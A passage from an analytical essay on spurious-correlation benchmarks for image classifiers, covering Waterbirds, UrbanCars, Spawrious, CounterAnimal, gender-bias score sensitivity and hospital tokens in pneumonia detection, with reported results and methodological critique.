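Hidayat also measured how often a network predicts the digit to which the background originally belonged. With eight backgrounds per digit, the rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's error rate was only 11.6%, so some reshuffled images must have kept a background from their own digit, and even a perfect classifier would have a rate above zero. This measure would not work on Waterbirds because, with two classes, every mistake on a mismatched image agrees with the background, whether the network relied on it or just failed to recognize the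 bird.

The thesis did not test Waterbirds, and in its training data the shortcut always predicted the label. Its results also depended heavily on the training objective. With eight backgrounds per digit, replacing the squared-error loss with the more common cross-entropy loss lowered a single network's accuracy on the reshuffled test by 33.1 points. As Hidayat acknowledges, new backgrounds also differ from familiar ones in more than their link to the label. The experiment shows that the two kinds of shift can give very different results, but the difference may not be the same size for photographs of birds.

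### Different examples in groups of the same size

Worst-group accuracy depends on which training images are in each group as well as how many. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) studied ways to select a small training set from a large one, and trained ResNet-50s on subsets of about 480 images, a tenth of the Waterbirds training set. Their own method favours images with visual features that are rare in the set but also occur in similar images. In the subset it chose, 18.8% of images had mismatched backgrounds, compared with 4.0% in a random subset.

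To test whether this difference in group sizes explained their results, they drew three more subsets with the same number of images from each group. They also placed birds on four replacement backgrounds and counted how often a network classified the same bird correctly on all four, which is close to a direct test of whether it ignores the background.

| Training subset | Mismatched backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all four backgrounds |
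|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Difficult examples | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Random, same group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Easy examples | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' selection | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

Training on difficult examples gave a worst-group accuracy almost 12 points lower than training on easy ones, although the group sizes were identical. Easy examples did no better than random ones, so the gap comes from difficult examples lowering accuracy. Some of the difficult images may be mislabelled or show atypical birds, which would matter more in a set of 480 images than in the full set. Subsampling and upweighting control only the size or weight of each group, not how difficult its examples are.

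The networks in the first two rows have practically the same worst-group accuracy, but one classified birds correctly on all four backgrounds far more often. The comparison is imperfect because the second measure is not limited to the worst group, and most birds in Waterbirds are landbirds. Still, it suggests that one network failed largely because it followed the background and the other because it had learned less about the birds, a difference that worst-group accuracy does not show.

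Zhang and colleagues' own selection beat a random subset with the same group sizes by 4.9 points. This result is less certain than the effect of difficult examples, because the sampling error for 642 test images at this accuracy is about ±3.7 points.

### What the variants gain and lose by being artificial

The clearest results come from the least natural images. Joshi, Xue and colleagues could change how fast a network learns a shortcut because they generated the objects, and Alavi could randomize the background because the birds were cut-outs. Fully synthetic data allow finer control. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varies how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it, and finds that deeper networks are more prone to shortcuts. SpuCoMNIST, a set of digit images from the BigML group at UCLA, lets users adjust the difficulty of the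 spurious feature and the amount of noise.

Ordinary photographs rarely permit such changes. Alavi's mitigation method, which trains on edited images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on UrbanCars with exact edits but only 72.0% with edits from an image generator. Many of the generated edits had passed an automatic check without changing the background they were supposed to replace. On CelebA, where gender is not a separate layer of the image, the method did no better than ordinary training (42.8% compared with 44.8%). A researcher who tested the method only on composites would greatly overestimate how well it works on real photographs.

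Artificial designs also simplify how features occur together. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are independent for a given type of car, but in reality cows are much more likely to be in fields than on crosswalks. Examples with exactly one misleading feature may therefore be rarer in practice, as may the errors that come from removing one shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) adds that the newer synthetic benchmarks still cover few spurious correlations and use narrow tasks where the designer knows the groups in advance.

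A controlled variant of a benchmark can prove that a property matters, and one clear case is enough to refute the assumption that a good score on one shortcut implies robustness to others. But controlled variants cannot show how common or how large the problem is in photographs that were not assembled for a test. SpuCoAnimals is a better guide to that than UrbanCars because its images are real, but it does not allow one feature to be changed while the rest of the picture stays the same.

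## Whether the results hold for pretrained models and real failures

Almost every score so far comes from a network trained on the benchmark's own images. Many people now use vision-language models zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. Such a model never learns from the Waterbirds training set, so a low score must have another cause.

### Vision-language models on Waterbirds and Spawrious

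CLIP models match pictures with written descriptions, whereas generative models such as Qwen3-VL answer questions in words. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested both kinds in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They asked Qwen3-VL whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird and told it to ignore the background. For Spawrious, they asked for the dog's breed and gave the same instruction. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

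| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CLIP | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 82.2 | 31.5 | 70.6 |
| Waterbirds, no mismatched training images | 33.4 | 27.6 | 31.5 | 70.6 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 92.4 | 85.7 |
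| Spawrious, many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 87.2 | 81.8 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |

On the standard Waterbirds test, Qwen3-VL did slightly worse than a model trained in the ordinary way. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched images from the training set, Qwen3-VL did far better than the ordinarily trained model, because the removal affects only models that train on that set.

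The difficulty levels of Spawrious have little relation to the pretrained models' scores. Ordinary training had its lowest score on the medium one-to-one version, where CLIP and Qwen3-VL had some of their highest. For a model that does not train on Spawrious, the versions differ only in which combinations of breed and scenery appear in the test.

Qwen3-VL's score also depends on an instruction to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance drops significantly without it. The instruction identifies the spurious feature, so only someone who already knows that feature could write it.

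Qwen3-VL's overall accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.5%, but this figure and the worst-group score do not identify the group on which it did worst. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives accuracies by group for an early CLIP model from OpenAI:

| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

This CLIP model scored higher for both kinds of bird when the background matched, although it had not been trained on Waterbirds. Its pretraining data had presumably already linked birds with scenery. The wrong labels in Waterbirds explain little of the low score for waterbirds on land. Even if the model was marked wrong on every mislabelled landbird in that group, removing those images would raise the score from 70.1% to only about 75%.

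Zero-shot scores vary widely between studies. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a CLIP model on Waterbirds, 52 points above the figure in Roder and Schweighofer's table. The two teams used different CLIP models and may have worded the class descriptions differently. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) finds that the classification scores of generative models depend critically on the test procedure and the quality of the labels. A single zero-shot score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about a model, and even weaker evidence about a family of models.

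Rubinstein and colleagues also cut the birds out and placed them on a grey background, which raised CLIP's score from 83.6% to 96.0%. However, they used the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify. When they chose it without the label, the score rose only to 86.8%, which is closer to what a user could obtain. The higher score shows what CLIP could do if something else reliably located the bird.

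### Correlations in a model's own training data

The Waterbirds training set contains a deliberate correlation that the test set breaks. With a pretrained model, the benchmark's designers control only the test set. Waterbirds may detect that a model learned to associate birds with water from pictures on the web, but it would miss a learned link between umbrellas and rain.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* makes this argument and adds that researchers can search CelebA's 40 labeled attributes for pairs that occur together, but they can't label every possible feature in billions of web images. Public test images may also be in the pretraining data, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization.

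Researchers can still use the older tests to compare pretrained models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models, without further training, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
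|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A model's ImageNet accuracy thus predicts its CelebA score fairly well but its UrbanCars score poorly. For example, two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on UrbanCars.

Larger models tend to have other advantages, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 lower on CelebA and 4.2 lower on UrbanCars. The larger model did better on UrbanCars in about half of the comparisons, so the average does not mean that larger models are generally less robust.

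Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations on UrbanCars to its having two shortcuts, compared with one in CelebA. But UrbanCars also uses composite images and involves classifying cars instead of hair, so any of these differences could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the number of shortcuts, they would have to run the same models on versions of UrbanCars with one shortcut and with two.

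### CounterAnimal and the objections to it

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, searched for backgrounds that mislead CLIP itself. They built their test, CounterAnimal, as follows:

1. Collect 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. Discard unclear or mislabelled photographs by hand, and label the background of each remaining one.
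3. Run one CLIP model on all of them, and keep the animals for which its accuracy differs by more than 5% between backgrounds.
4. Put the photographs with the background on which it did best in an easy group, and those with the background on which it did worst in a hard group.

The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model's overall accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. For example, it recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

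That 30-point drop is probably an overestimate, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using this model's own results. Some of the differences they selected would have been due to chance or to unusually difficult photographs. Results for other models partly avoid this problem. The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
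|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

In these pairs, the CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers lose similar amounts of accuracy, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet classifiers are more robust and that CounterAnimal contains correlations specific to CLIP. Some CLIP models do compare worse, such as a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, whose accuracy fell by 20.0 points from 73.2%. But much of the drop seems to be common to both kinds of model, which would be expected if the hard photographs were harder to classify in general.

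Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds, which should have eliminated the difference if backgrounds caused all of it. For one CLIP model, the difference fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. For AlphaCLIP, a version that takes a mask marking the animal but still receives the whole picture, it fell only from 17.0 to 15.2. The first experiment also cropped and enlarged the animals, so some of the improvement may have come from their size rather than the missing background.

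For each error, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, divided the image into regions, blocked the model from using each region in turn, and measured how much this weakened its answer. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. By this measure, backgrounds account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point gap in error rates.

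Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may undercount the effect of backgrounds in these cases, because when a spotted coat fits both animals, a little evidence from the background could decide the answer even though the coat matters most.

The two replies therefore give different estimates of the effect, about a tenth and about two fifths of the gap, but both imply that most of CounterAnimal's drop does not come from reliance on backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues also found that backgrounds can matter a great deal. They used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, and a CLIP model's accuracy fell by almost 24 points on average. The drop was more than 50 points for three classes and close to zero for three others. Flaws in the generated images may account for some of the loss.

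Results on CounterAnimal and UrbanCars also conflict about which pretrained model to choose. On CounterAnimal, larger models had smaller drops, and more training data alone made little difference. On UrbanCars, models trained on more data scored better, and model size did not matter. The only consistent finding was that carefully filtered training data helped. Conflicting benchmark results are thus a problem for comparing pretrained models as well as mitigation methods.

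### Starting from a model's mistakes

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from a model's errors rather than from a particular feature. It takes 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and collects the 11,225 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model says it is raining.

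They then tested each explanation. An image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature present. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
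|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is low by design, because the test consists of questions it had already answered wrongly. The generated pictures are better evidence because they were not individually chosen for GPT-4o's errors. It still scored 36 points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

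The 30-point rule is lenient because there are only ten pictures of each kind. If a model's true accuracy were 70% on both kinds, chance would still produce such a difference about one time in nine. If three models made independent errors, about 30% of harmless features would pass. Of the actual candidates, 64% passed, so many of the 124 correlations are probably real, but some may not be.

As on Waterbirds, a warning helped. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt asked it to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more from further training. After training on generated pictures of some correlations, it improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations it had not seen, but its overall performance fell by 14 points. It may have learned partly to avoid the obvious answer, which would help on questions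 designed to mislead but hurt on others.

Other papers have found related failures, most of which Waterbirds would miss. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested leading models on images altered to contradict common knowledge. The models answered correctly only 17% of the time and gave the answer that common knowledge suggests 76% of the time. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that influenced its answers more than expected, and found over 220 failures, including ones caused by spurious correlations, ambiguous words and text in images. CLIP handled spurious correlations better than linear classifiers did, but handled the other two much worse.

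### Gender-bias scores that change with the background

Benchmarks of gender bias have a similar problem. They compare a model's answers about men and women, but photographs of men and women also differ in their objects and settings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied four collections of real photographs: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture, with no information about the person's appearance, predicted the person's gender with 71% to 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

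For generative models, the bias score is the difference in how often the model answers "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Hirota and colleagues computed the score $M$ on the original images and $M'$ on edited ones, and reported the relative change

$$
\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|.
$$

The edits hid some objects, blurred the background, or changed the colours or brightness. A separate study with human viewers confirmed that the edits did not affect how people perceived gender. The largest changes in the score were 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP models. Individual results include these:

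| Model | Dataset | Edit | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | COCO-gender | Slight background blur | 166% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | MIAP | 10% of objects hidden | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | FACET | 10% of objects hidden | 41% |
| EAGLE-8B | MIAP | Strong colour change | 21% |

Typical changes were smaller. Hiding 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20% on average. Changes in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of these datasets, usually had an effect of less than 10%.

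Relative changes can make a small difference look large. If a model said "yes" 1 percentage point more often for men and the edit raised this to 2.7 points, the change would be 170%. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores close to zero, which limits this problem but does not remove it. Their measure also ignores direction, so a large change does not show whether the original score was too high or too low.

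They interpret the changes as evidence that the scores partly measure responses to objects and backgrounds instead of gender. That is plausible, but the experiment does not fully separate the effects of setting and gender. Blurring every background makes the pictures unlike the originals, which could change a model's answers even if men and women had appeared in identical settings. A stronger test would swap backgrounds between the photographs of men and women, so that both appeared in the same scenes.

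The result matters for CelebA because its photographs of men and women may also differ in lighting, pose or setting. A low score on blond men could then reflect one of those features, even though researchers using the benchmark would attribute it to gender. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes under such edits, and researchers could report the same measure for worst-group accuracy.

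### From benchmark gains to failures in hospitals

The standard example of a real failure comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in *PLOS Medicine*. Its pneumonia detectors relied on hospitals' metal tokens, and their performance varied between hospitals.

A token can identify the hospital, which helps a model predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of training scans, and 30% of patients at A and 2% at B have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are then 21 times as high at A. If a shadow on the lung multiplies the odds by five, a model that recognizes the hospital should estimate a 68% chance of pneumonia for a scan with that shadow from A and a 9% chance for one from B.

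Both estimates are right for those hospitals, so using the token would improve the model's score on a test with more scans from A and B. If a third hospital used the same token as A but had B's rate of pneumonia, the model would still estimate 68% when the right answer was 9%.

This example resembles CelebA more than Waterbirds. Pneumonia is the less common label at both hospitals, just as blond hair is among both women and men. Scans of patients with pneumonia at B make up 1% of the total, about the same share as blond men in CelebA. Group DRO or last-layer retraining could reduce the model's reliance on the token if someone had recorded the hospital for each scan. But a new hospital may use a token the model has never seen, and neither Waterbirds nor CelebA tests this.

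Experiments on medical data only partly support applying the benchmarks' rankings of methods to other data. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Citybirds, the near-copy of Waterbirds, did no better on the CheXpert X-rays than resampling, a sensible default. Le and colleagues found that their medical models were still susceptible to spurious correlations after last-layer retraining, one of the best methods on Waterbirds. Outside medicine, choosing a method by its results on the closest benchmark gave a small gain on Dollar Street.

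These experiments used existing datasets, and the CheXpert groups are based on race and gender rather than hospital. The experiments therefore do not show whether a method that scores well on Waterbirds would have prevented the failure that Zech and colleagues described. A comparison across hospitals alone could not settle this, because hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and diagnostic habits as well as their tokens. A method might narrow the gap between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the tokens. Researchers could check by covering or swapping the tokens and counting how often the prediction changes.

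Researchers could test the benchmarks' practical value directly by ranking several methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, then training a pneumonia detector with each. They would freeze the detectors and run them on new scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Doctors would not see the predictions, so errors could not affect patients. The benchmarks would have predictive validity if the methods ranked similarly on the new scans.

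Such a test would need many patients. Suppose one model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and another 85%, and they disagree on 10% of the cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 310 patients with pneumonia. At a hospital where 2% of patients have it, finding that many would take more than 15,000 scans.
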